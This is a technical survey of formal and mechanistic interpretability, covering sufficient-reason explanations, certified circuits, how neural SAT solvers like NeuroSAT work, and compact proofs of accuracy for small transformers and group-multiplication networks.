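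The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Here the certificate is an input that matches the original on the chosen features but that the network puts in a different class. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could get the answer to any NP question in a single step, and #P is the counting counterpart of NP. Most theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly harder than NP and that #P is harder still.

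Perceptrons are easy to explain because each feature changes the sum by a fixed amount. To find the smallest sufficient set, we rank the features by how strongly they support the verdict and fix them in that order until the remaining features can't change it. ReLU networks are hard to explain because they can represent any logical formula. For such a network, the empty set is sufficient exactly when the formula has the same truth value under every assignment, so explaining the network's verdict can be as hard as satisfiability.

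These are worst-case results, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that low complexity is what people mean by interpretability. The exact 2-SAT classifier avoids the worst case because each step of the single pass only requires deciding one 2-SAT formula, which takes polynomial time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report polynomial-time methods for monotonic classifiers in general, in which raising a feature can move the class in only one direction. But a trained network is not guaranteed to be monotonic, let alone to compute 2-SAT, so a solver has to analyze its weights.

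Software that proves facts about networks could handle under 100 neurons in 2017 and about 10 million in 2023–2025, according to Bassan's *Formal XAI*, but state-of-the-art models are still too large for it. Finding a minimal reason also requires a hard proof for every feature. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), by Bassan, Yizhak Elboher and colleagues, reduces the computation by starting with a smaller network, built so that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. Such a set may contain features the original doesn't need, so the method enlarges the small network in stages and drops more features each time.

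Current tools also weaken the guarantee, which now holds only while the features outside the set stay within a small distance of their original values. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses this version for networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs, with distances of 0.05 and 0.01. Its method frees many pixels at once. It calculates a limit on how far each pixel could shift the scores, and frees a group if the combined shifts couldn't overturn the verdict. It considers the pixels together because two that are each irrelevant alone may still matter in combination. The paper compares the method with VeriX+, the best earlier tool.

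| Network | VeriX+: pixels held | Seconds | FAME: pixels held | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and found smaller sets on three. Its limits are conservative, so it may keep pixels that an exact solver would free. It can still find smaller sets than VeriX+, whose sets are minimal, because a minimal set is one from which no pixel can be removed, and a different set may be smaller. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network for which exact methods are intractable.

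A set of 122 of the 784 pixels in a digit image is a modest reduction, given that the other pixels are allowed to change only slightly. Allowing only small changes would make the definition trivial for clause features. A clause is either present or absent, so it cannot change by less than 1, and the empty set would be a sufficient reason for every verdict. The definition would have to limit the number of clauses that may change instead.

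### From inputs to circuits

The same software can give guarantees about a network's parts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a circuit whose outputs stay within a set tolerance of the full network's when the other components are fixed at zero. Researchers usually check this on sample inputs, but Hadad and colleagues require it for every input within a small distance of the samples. To prove it, they join a copy of the circuit to the network so both receive the same input, then use a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs.

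On four image datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling met this stricter standard. The certified circuits all met it by construction and were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, they averaged 16 neurons, compared with 13 for the sampled circuits, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second. A companion guarantee holds for any values that the components outside the circuit could take on nearby inputs, which addresses the objection that setting them to zero is arbitrary.

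Circuits are harder to minimise than input reasons, because adding a component can break a circuit that worked. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six units whose outputs the network combines by XOR to compute x₂. One unit outputs x₂ and two others both output x₁. These three form a working circuit, since the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ does not, so a search that drops one component at a time would miss the smaller circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this problem disappears when a circuit must satisfy both guarantees together, under certain conditions on the range of values the other components may take. A single pass of removals then finds a circuit with no smaller working circuit inside it.

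Unlike sufficient reasons, these circuits can differ between networks that compute the same function, so they provide information about the mechanism. They identify which components matter near certain inputs, but not what those components compute. A certified circuit would still need an interpretation, and the guarantee would not cover that interpretation.

### The reasons a reasoner cites

People who solve a logic puzzle usually give a different kind of reason. Kardeş and DeDeo (2025), in *Explaining Necessary Truths*, discuss a puzzle that, with the variables renamed, has these clauses:

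(not a or not b or not c or not d), (not a or not b or d), (a or not c), (b or not c or not d), (c or not d), (c or d)

The only solution makes *a* and *c* true and *b* and *d* false. A natural explanation starts from the last two clauses, which require *c* to be true whatever *d* is. Then the third clause makes *a* true, the first two rule out *b*, and the fourth rules out *d*. Most people would probably consider *c* the key step.

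*c* has no such status in logic. Extending the earlier derivation to clauses of one to four literals gives 80 possible clauses, and the sufficient reason for "satisfiable" is the absence of the 15 that the solution makes false. All four variables appear equally often in those 15. Explaining why no other assignment works requires all six clauses, because deleting any of them would allow another solution.

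Kardeş and DeDeo propose that the reasons people give come from the search for a solution. People may cite a step that simplified the problem or a wrong guess they had to correct. To test this, Kardeş and DeDeo gave puzzles to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Each puzzle had four variables, four to six clauses and one solution, and every clause was needed to make the solution unique. There were 400 puzzles of each type, in 20 shuffled versions, for about 32,000 runs. GPT-4o wrote out its solution, checked it, and then named one variable as the main reason for the answer.

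A unit clause contains a single literal, so it fixes a variable immediately. Resolution here means combining two clauses such as (c or d) and (c or not d) to fix *c*. Backtracking means returning to an assumption that led to a contradiction. The table shows how often GPT-4o cited the variable concerned.

| Source of the reason | Cited when available | Cited when it had no competitor |
|---|---|---|
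| Unit clause | 52% | 68% |
| Resolution | about 35% | 50% |
| Backtracking | 36% | 38% |

Picking one of the four variables at random would give 25%. GPT-4o was also much more likely to cite a variable in any of these roles if it appeared in more clauses than the others. The backtracking result is the most surprising, since the variable matters only because of the order in which GPT-4o searched. However, the prompt told GPT-4o to keep track of false assumptions and report one at the end, which may have made it more likely to cite those variables.

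Kardeş and DeDeo offer the experiment as proof that their theory makes testable predictions, and caution that it is not evidence about how people explain such solutions. It also gives little evidence of what happens inside GPT-4o, which may solve a puzzle one way and describe its method differently, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with addition.

The theory does predict where such explanations should become hard to find. The hardest formulas tend to have no unit clauses or easy resolutions, and their variables all appear about equally often, so nothing in them stands out as a reason. Kardeş and DeDeo expect people to struggle to explain the solutions of such formulas, or even to see them as explainable, and they plan experiments with undergraduates.

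## Learned solvers for harder satisfiability problems: explaining partial success

Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that decides whether any given formula with three or more literals per clause is satisfiable. A network can still learn to classify most formulas in a particular collection correctly. The best-known example is NeuroSAT, which Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) described in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*.

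### NeuroSAT

NeuroSAT is a graph neural network, which represents its input as nodes joined by lines and passes lists of numbers, called messages, between neighbouring nodes. Each literal and each clause has a node, and lines join each clause to its literals and each literal to its negation. Every node holds an embedding of 128 numbers. In each round, the clauses update their embeddings using messages from their literals, and then the literals update theirs using messages from their clauses and their negations. All literals share one learned update rule and all clauses share another, so the same weights can be applied to a formula of any size for any number of rounds. At the end, the network computes a number, called a vote, from each literal's embedding, and the average vote determines the verdict.

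The only training label for each formula was a single bit, satisfiable or unsatisfiable. To stop the network from relying on crude statistics, the researchers generated formulas in pairs. They added random clauses to a formula until it became unsatisfiable, then made a satisfiable version by negating one literal in the last clause. For formulas with 40 variables, the two differ in one literal out of about a thousand.

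After training on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. When it succeeded on a satisfiable formula, the votes leaned weakly towards "unsatisfiable" for several rounds, then nearly all switched to "satisfiable" with high confidence. On other formulas, the votes kept leaning weakly towards "unsatisfiable" however long the network ran.

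At the switch, the literals' embeddings separated into two groups. Selsam and colleagues found the groups with a standard clustering algorithm, made one group true and the other false, and then tried the reverse. This gave a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, although the network's training data contained no assignments. Extra rounds helped with larger formulas. At 200 variables, NeuroSAT solved under 10% of the satisfiable formulas in the 26 rounds used in training, and 25% in four times as many rounds.

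NeuroSAT was never competitive with conventional solvers, some of which handle practical problems with millions of variables. Learned solvers still trail them. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) compared NeuroSAT and a successor, QuerySAT, with Focused Metropolis Search, a conventional method that repeatedly picks a violated clause and considers flipping one of its variables. They retrained NeuroSAT without labels, which made it much better at finding solutions. The first two columns show the share of satisfiable formulas with up to 256 variables that each method solved. The last shows the average time on 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables.

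| Solver | 3-SAT | 4-SAT | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 14.6 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 134.4 |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 1.8 |

Other researchers use networks to guide a conventional solver, which preserves the solver's guarantee of a correct answer, as *GraphBench* (2025) notes. Researchers also continue to work on networks that solve formulas by themselves, often small ones. *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (2026) includes a network for 3-SAT formulas with 20 variables and 91 clauses that can revise any value in its proposed assignment as it runs.

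### What the success rate consists of

Suppose a solver answers "satisfiable" only when it has found a satisfying assignment, and "unsatisfiable" otherwise. If half the formulas are satisfiable and it solves a fraction s of those, its accuracy is

½ + ½·s

For s = 0.70, that is 85%, the same as NeuroSAT's accuracy. The details differ slightly, since NeuroSAT wrongly calls 4% of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable and is right about a few satisfiable formulas for which clustering gives no solution. But the calculation suggests that the 96% accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas needs little explanation. NeuroSAT seems to have no way of refuting a formula, and it answers "unsatisfiable" when its search has found nothing.

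NeuroSAT's 70% success rate needs explaining, and it depends on both the network and the formulas. For modular addition, the explanation was that the network carries out a program h and that h computes the target function. NeuroSAT doesn't compute its target function on every input, so the second part has to change. An explanation of its success would identify a heuristic H that the network uses and a property P of these formulas that makes H succeed. It should also account for the failures as cases where the formula lacks P or the network carries out H badly.

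In the same study, Selsam and colleagues trained the NeuroSAT design on formulas in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three contradictions, each three to nine clauses long. The resulting network, NeuroUNSAT, classified every test formula correctly. In 98% of cases, the literals in the contradiction formed their own cluster, and the researchers concluded that the network had probably memorised the three patterns. Here H is the search for those patterns, and P is that every unsatisfiable formula contains one and no satisfiable formula does. Together, H and P explain the perfect score and predict failure on any other contradiction. The researchers knew P because they had built it into the data, whereas for NeuroSAT they had to look for both H and P.

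### Support

In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked inside NeuroSAT for quantities that people had already used to design satisfiability heuristics. The most important was support. Under a given assignment, a variable supports a clause if its literal is the only true one in that clause. A variable's support is therefore the number of clauses that would become false if we flipped its value.

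Take the clauses (a or b), (a or not b) and (not a or b), with *a* true and *b* false. The third clause is false. Variable *a* supports the first clause, because it alone makes that clause true, and *b* supports none. Flipping either variable would repair the third clause, but flipping *a* would break the first, while flipping *b* breaks nothing and solves the formula. WalkSAT, a classic heuristic, starts from a random assignment and repeatedly flips variables in violated clauses. Some versions favor flipping variables that support few clauses.

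Shoham and colleagues ran the trained network for 500 rounds on 3-SAT formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the embeddings vary most. The first direction accounted for about 90% of the variance and the second for about 8%. A literal's sign along the first direction gave its truth value, and a literal and its negation had opposite signs in 93% to 98% of cases. After one round, this assignment was exactly the majority vote, which makes each variable true if it appears at least as often without "not" as with it.

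A literal's distance from zero along the same direction reflected how many clauses it supported. In successful runs on formulas with 3.75 to 4.25 clauses per variable, 81% of literals supporting no clauses lay within 1.5 of zero, and 92% of those supporting three lay 2.6 to 3.2 away.

This is good evidence that the network represents support, but it is harder to establish whether the network uses support to decide what to flip. In successful runs, 76% of literals supporting one clause lay in the expected range, compared with 60% when the network ended close to a solution without reaching it and 43% when it ended far away. These differences don't show that the network uses support, because a search that failed for another reason might also leave the embeddings in disorder.

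In another test, Shoham and colleagues changed the input by adding one clause that contradicted three variables whose values are the same in every solution. The formulas had up to about 15,000 clauses. The three variables moved into the region near zero, whereas a clause about three less constrained variables had no such effect. The researchers judged this by eye from 100 plots. They also call the region near zero a range of "uncertainty", which may be the better label here, since each of the three variables would still support several clauses if it kept its original value.

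They also trained simpler networks. One replaced NeuroSAT's update rules with simpler ones and learned from the usual labels. The other, with 91% fewer adjustable constants, failed to learn from the labels but could learn to copy NeuroSAT's embeddings. Shoham and colleagues describe the accuracy of both as identical to the original's, but their appendix reports different shares of random formulas solved:

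| Clauses per variable | NeuroSAT | Simpler rules | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| 4.0 | 67% | 70% | 45% |
| 4.1 | 48% | 32% | 32% |
| 4.2 | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| 4.25 | 43% | 26% | 16% |

Also, the copy learned from compressed versions of whole embeddings, not from support specifically, so even a perfect copy wouldn't show that support was what mattered.

Finally, they rewrote NeuroSAT as a short "textbook" algorithm. It starts from the majority vote, works out every variable's support during the first 30 rounds, then keeps flipping variables, mostly ones with low support. They say the algorithm captures NeuroSAT's guiding principles but doesn't copy it exactly. They make no claim about what guides the network's flips in the first 30 rounds, so their account leaves out the part of the search with the most flips per round. In those rounds the network flips tens of variables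 per round and gets closer to a solution. After that it averages fewer than two flips per round.

A version of WalkSAT that flips only variables with a support of 0 or 1 converged about 1.5 times as fast as the ordinary version. That shows support is useful to a solver, but not that NeuroSAT relies on it. None of the tests moved a literal towards zero in the running network to see whether its value flipped more often, which would have been a more direct test.

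### A search in continuous space

A second account compares these networks to methods for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. One such method, a semidefinite relaxation, replaces each variable's truth value with a vector of length 1, which can point in any direction in a space of many dimensions. Another vector, *t*, stands for "true". For two-literal clauses, the method scores (a or b) as

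(3 + t·a + t·b − a·b) / 4

where the dot between two vectors gives 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. If every vector equals *t* or its opposite, the score is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Negating a variable reverses its vector. For the three clauses in the last example, the scores add up to

(9 + t·a + t·b + a·b) / 4

The total reaches its maximum of 3 when *a*, *b* and *t* all point the same way, which makes both variables true. A solver starts from random vectors and moves them to raise the total, then rounds each variable to true or false according to which side of *t* its vector is on. In a larger satisfiable formula, the vectors tend to form two clusters, one for true and one for false.

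Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, compared this process with a simplified NeuroSAT. They discarded the votes and classified formulas only by how clearly the embeddings separated into two clusters, which gave the same 85% accuracy. On several hundred random formulas with two-literal clauses, they also computed the relaxation's total from the embeddings after each round, and it rose as the network ran. Different random starting embeddings often led to different solutions. The network solved 89% of satisfiable 40-variable formulas with 32 starts, compared with 80% with one.

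In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) found similar clusters in related networks. The number of violated clauses fell quickly at first and then slowly, as in many optimisation methods. They propose that each round works like a small step that increases a hidden measure of clause satisfaction.

The evidence fits this explanation, but it would fit many other procedures too. Any search that approaches a solution will reduce the number of violated clauses, and the relaxation's total will usually rise as that number falls. The semidefinite problem is also convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best, but the networks do get stuck. Mojžíšek and colleagues conclude that the hidden measure must be a different, non-convex one. When Hůla and colleagues trained a network directly on a score like the relaxation's, its accuracy was only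 about 73%. They acknowledge that the precise mechanism is unknown, and the later paper leaves it to future work to derive the update equations from an explicit objective.

This account may be compatible with the one based on support. Suppose each variable has some probability of being true and the network takes small steps to lower the expected number of violated clauses. Changing one variable's probability affects a clause only to the extent that the clause's other literals are likely to be false. For a variable that is almost certainly true, the pull to stay true is roughly the number of clauses it supports, and the pull to flip is the number of violated clauses that flipping it would satisfy. A network that worked this way would compute support as part of each step. Evidence for one account therefore needn't count against the other, though the calculation doesn't show that NeuroSAT works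 this way.

Conventional exact solvers add "learned clauses", which record combinations of values that have already led to a contradiction. *G4SATBench* (2023) added such clauses to formulas in advance. A backtracking search could then solve the formulas in a few steps, but networks trained on the original formulas still did poorly on them, which suggests that the networks had not learned this kind of search.

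### Rules that come with a proof

Networks can carry out an exact search if they have enough steps. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) proves that for any number of variables p and any number of clauses, some transformer decides 3-SAT by writing out its search. The transformer follows DPLL, a classic method that assumes a value for a variable, deduces what follows, and goes back to change an assumption when a contradiction appears. It needs at most p·2^(p+1) steps, whatever the number of clauses, because it checks all the clauses at once when making deductions. For 20 variables, the limit is about 42 million steps.

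This transformer's weights were constructed rather than trained, so there is no doubt about what it does. The explanation has the same form as the one for modular addition. The theorem doesn't establish whether a transformer trained on such searches would learn the same procedure.

The closest comparison for a trained network is Sudoku, which also requires satisfying many constraints together. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. They report that the model organises information by rows, columns and boxes instead of cell by cell. They also found neurons in the last MLP layer that each detect when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell and raise that digit's score.

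If the network has eliminated the other eight digits correctly, the remaining digit must be right, so this rule needs no property P to explain why it works. Support doesn't guarantee that a variable is correct, because wrong variables can have plenty of support and correct ones can have none.

### Why would the heuristic succeed?

We can work out part of the answer by hand for some formulas. In a planted formula, the generator picks an assignment first and then draws only clauses that this assignment satisfies. NeuroSAT solved every planted formula in tests by Shoham and colleagues, although it had never trained on any.

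Take a planted formula with 15 three-literal clauses per variable, so that each variable appears about 45 times. Under the planted solution, a clause can have any of seven patterns of true and false literals, since the eighth, all false, is excluded. Two consequences follow:

- Of the 21 literals in the seven patterns, 12 are true. Each variable's correct literal therefore makes up about 4/7 of its appearances, and a majority vote should get roughly 83% of the variables right.
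- Three of the seven patterns have exactly one true literal. In the planted solution, each variable therefore supports about 6.4 clauses on average, and only about 0.2% of variables support none.

If the search has set every variable correctly except one, the wrong variable can't support any clause, because a clause that only its wrong value made true would be false in the planted solution. Low support therefore identifies the wrong variable almost perfectly. With 4.5 clauses per variable, though, the signal is much weaker, because about 15% of the correct variables would also support nothing.

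This explains why a majority vote is a good start on dense planted formulas and why support is a good guide near the end. It doesn't explain how the search gets from 83% of the variables to nearly all of them, or why NeuroSAT also solved the sparser planted formulas.

Ordinary random formulas have no planted solution to bias the counts. Most of what researchers know about them comes from statistical physics, which studies how the set of solutions changes as the number of clauses per variable grows. In very large random 3-SAT formulas, the solutions separate into clusters at about 3.86 clauses per variable and disappear at 4.267. Skenderi and colleagues estimated the highest number of clauses per variable at which each solver still usually succeeds. Their estimate for NeuroSAT was 3.8, just below the point where the clusters form.

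The splitting of the solutions into clusters doesn't by itself explain why NeuroSAT fails. In 3-SAT, both QuerySAT, another neural network, and Focused Metropolis Search kept working after the split, up to densities of 4.1 and 4.2 respectively. In 4-SAT, where the clusters form at 9.38, Focused Metropolis Search continued to 9.8, but both networks failed before the clusters formed, NeuroSAT at about 8.1 or below and QuerySAT at 9.1. Explaining NeuroSAT's limit would require showing what its updates get wrong at that density. Skenderi and colleagues' estimates can't show this, because they obtained them by running the solvers on formulas of increasing size, not by analysing how the solvers work.

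## Maximum and group multiplication: explanation as a short proof

If a network has few enough possible inputs, anyone can find its accuracy by running it on all of them, without understanding it. Someone who does understand the network should be able to skip some of that work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test of explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number b. The explanation does well if b is close to the true accuracy and the proof takes little computation to check. A compact proof is one that takes less computation to check than running the network on every input.

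Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem, proved once by hand, that a program given a network's weights will return a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one network. The record is far longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. If the explanation that inspired the program is wrong, the bound may be too low to be useful, but it will still be valid.

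A program that always returns 0 needs almost no computation but proves nothing about the network's accuracy, while brute force finds the exact accuracy by running the network on every input. A proof between these extremes has to account for the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing fills those parts with values from random inputs, but a proof has to assume the values that would lower accuracy the most.

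### Networks that find the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention layer with a single head and no MLP layer. They trained on fewer than 2.5% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and on average they got 99.92% of all inputs right.

The network gives its answer at the last position, where three things determine the scores: how much attention each of the four numbers gets, what each number adds to the scores when attended to, and a direct contribution from the last number that bypasses the attention layer. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head attends mostly to large numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, whichever number comes last. For the input (12, 40, 39, 7), 40 therefore gets about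 77% of the attention and 39 gets nearly all the rest. With one 40 and three 39s, 40 would still get 53%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only around 0.01% of inputs contain nothing larger. The order of the numbers and the direct contribution make little difference.

This explanation is easy to accept. The proofs test how much of the checking it can replace.

### Four proofs in order of cost

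Brute force uses no facts about the weights and runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 140 trillion operations.

The next proof, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For a given largest number, last number and wrong answer, each of the other numbers helps the wrong answer to some extent, depending on what it adds to the scores and how much attention it draws. A mixture of different numbers can't help the wrong answer more than repeated copies of the one that helps it most. So to show that the network is right on (12, 40, 5, 7), we only need to check inputs such as (12, 40, 12, 7) and (5, 40, 5, 7), which contain at most three different numbers. There are only 87,360 ways to choose a maximum, a last number and a smaller third number.

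The proof also assumes the worst order, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy only slightly because the network barely uses position. The proof calculates the attention scores and copying effects once and stores them in tables, so each case needs only a few more operations. The total number of operations falls by a factor of about 4 million, and the guaranteed accuracy is still 95.3%.

A proof that takes less computation can't check every combination of three numbers. The sub-cubic proof uses the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number is last, so it can group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for them. If the second-largest number is too close to the maximum, the proof counts the input as an error. It also takes the worst direct contribution without matching it to the rest of the input. These simplifications lower the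 guarantee to 70.2%.

Even that figure depends on a trick for adding worst cases. Suppose two terms share a variable y. The first is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. The second averages 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2, and is always within 1 of that average. Their sum is always at least 9, but adding their separate minimums gives only −1, because the minimums occur at different values of y. Gross and colleagues move the second term's average for each y into the first term. The first term is then always 10, the second is at least −1, and the bound is 9. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9%.

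The fourth proof simplifies the table that gives the attention score for every pair of a last number and another number. The table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, but each is nearly the product of one factor for its row and one for its column. The proof uses these 128 factors instead and bounds the error, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 67.5%. It is no faster than the sub-cubic proof at this size, because both still require multiplying out the weights that do the copying.

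| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Simplified attention table | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last column shows Gross and colleagues' measure of how much a proof takes from the network without explaining it. Brute force treats the network as an arbitrary list of 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about 1.1 billion numbers.

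### Length, tightness and faithfulness

Gross and colleagues applied 102 proof strategies to 151 networks that differed in their random starting weights. The strategies were brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic one. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained, but they also gave looser bounds.

The researchers compared different networks under the same strategy to separate faithfulness from length. When a network's attention table was closer to a product of row and column factors, the simplification described the network more faithfully and the bound was usually higher. The relationship was moderate, accounting for 41% of the variance in the bounds under the strategy with the clearest trend.

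If we pool all the strategies, the trend reverses, and more understanding goes with worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, since a shorter description of a network usually leaves more out. A bound therefore means little unless we also know the length of its proof, and we can compare explanations fairly only when they lead to proofs of similar length.

The proofs also exposed a gap in the explanation that few readers would have noticed. "The head copies the numbers it attends to" leaves out how the network copies 64 different numbers through activations of only 32 values. Gross and colleagues couldn't show that this works without multiplying out the weights, and they suspect this is because they don't fully understand how it works. Still, they concede that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

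With four numbers, brute force is still possible. With 20, it would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training the language model GPT-3 took. The cubic proof for 20 numbers took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for five numbers and 91.4% for ten.

Random sampling is a strong alternative to these proofs. Gross and colleagues used it to estimate the network's accuracy on 20 numbers at 99.5%, which is closer to the true accuracy than their bound. But a sample can miss a rare group of inputs on which the network always fails. The proofs bound the accuracy on separate groups of inputs, so they can still give a guarantee if some groups become more common than they were in training.

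### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues identify error without structure as the main obstacle. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors of size 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative. They mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 100. Someone who wants a guarantee has to allow for 100 unless they can prove that the errors cancel. The obvious way to prove this is to add up all the errors, which is the work the proof was supposed to avoid.

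The attention table is the product of several weight matrices. Simplifying the finished table causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix first would take less computation, but the proof then has to assume that the separate errors combine in the worst way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors fail to build up from layer to layer. In slides for a talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross calls unstructured noise the remaining bottleneck.

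The bounds also depend on the prover's skill. When the researchers simplified the direct contribution instead of the attention table, a standard way of bounding the error gave a guarantee of 0.0003%, while a cleverer one gave 63.3% for the same networks and the same simplification. A low bound may therefore mean only that nobody has found a better inequality yet.

### Rival accounts of group multiplication

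Researchers had already published competing explanations of networks trained to multiply in finite groups, so these networks were a good test of whether proofs could settle a dispute. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining two of them into a third. The rule is associative, one element (the identity) changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Modular addition is the special case where the group is cyclic. The group S3 consists of the six ways to rearrange three objects, and the product xy means doing y, then x.

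Let x swap 1 and 2, and let y swap 2 and 3. Then y leaves 1 alone and x sends it to 2, so xy sends 1 to 2. In the same way, xy sends 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. S3 is too small for these experiments, but it makes the accounts easy to follow.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks through representation theory, which studies how to write group elements as matrices so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. For S3, one can use the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, which rearrange its three corners in all six ways. According to this account, the network multiplies the matrices for x and y, then scores each candidate answer z by the trace (sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for xyz⁻¹. The trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation by 120°. Only the right answer makes xyz⁻¹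 the identity, so it gets the highest score. For modular addition, the matrices are all rotations and the account reduces to the clock algorithm.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that similar networks work by elimination. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, and a coset is the set we get by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element. For example, the two rearrangements in S3 that send 1 to 2 form a coset, and there are nine cosets of this kind, one for each choice of "i goes to j". Each hidden unit is associated with one coset. If xy belongs to that coset, the contributions from x and y cancel and the unit outputs zero. Otherwise, the unit raises the scores of all answers outside the coset, which include the right one, relative to those inside it.

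The table compares the accounts for the example above. The third column assumes that every coset not containing xy counts equally against its members. The last column is for a third account, described next.

| Candidate answer | Trace score | Cosets against it | Penalty in the third account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 (right) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
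| Swap 1 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Identity | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1→3, 3→2, 2→1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

In this idealised case, the trace score is always 2 minus the number of cosets that count against the answer. The two accounts describe different procedures but produce the same differences between scores, so nobody could distinguish them by their outputs.

### How the units fit together

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both accounts were right about individual units but left out how the units work together. The representation account doesn't explain how ReLU units multiply matrices. The coset account doesn't specify how active a unit should be when xy lies outside its coset, and the network could fail if many units happened to be inactive.

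Their own account starts from a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For S3, the corners of the triangle form one. Measured along a suitable direction and at a suitable scale, the positions of corners 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and −1. The unit for "i goes to j" takes the position of the corner that x sends to j, subtracts the position of the corner that y sends i to, and applies a ReLU. It then lowers the scores of all answers that send i to j, relative to the others.

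For the unit "2 goes to 2" in the example, x sends corner 1 to 2, and corner 1 has position 1. y sends 2 to corner 3, which has position −1. The unit's value is therefore 1 − (−1) = 2, and it penalises the identity and the swap of 1 and 3, which both send 2 to 2. For "1 goes to 2", which is true of xy, both corners are corner 1, so the difference is 0. Only three of the nine units are active in this example, with values 1, 1 and 2.

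For any other x and y, the same three values appear at different units. The correct answer therefore leads by the same margin for every input, so checking one input is enough.

The group S5, the 120 rearrangements of five objects, has two representations by 4-by-4 matrices, and networks learn one of them much more often than the other. This account explains the difference, which the representation account had left open, by the number of units each representation needs. The more common one has a ρ-set of five vectors and needs 5² = 25 units, while the other needs at least ten vectors and 100 units.

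### Turning the accounts into proofs

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, each with 128 hidden units. Their program uses an account of how a network works to build an idealised version of it. The program then calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised version and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. It counts the real network as correct on an input if the lead is larger than the possible difference.

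Brute force, which runs the network on all 14,400 pairs of elements, took 2.20 seconds on average. The proof based on ρ-sets took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks but almost no accuracy for most of the others, so the average guarantee was 50.4%. The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network, because the possible difference between the real and idealised networks was larger than the correct answer's lead in the idealised network. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the representation account either.

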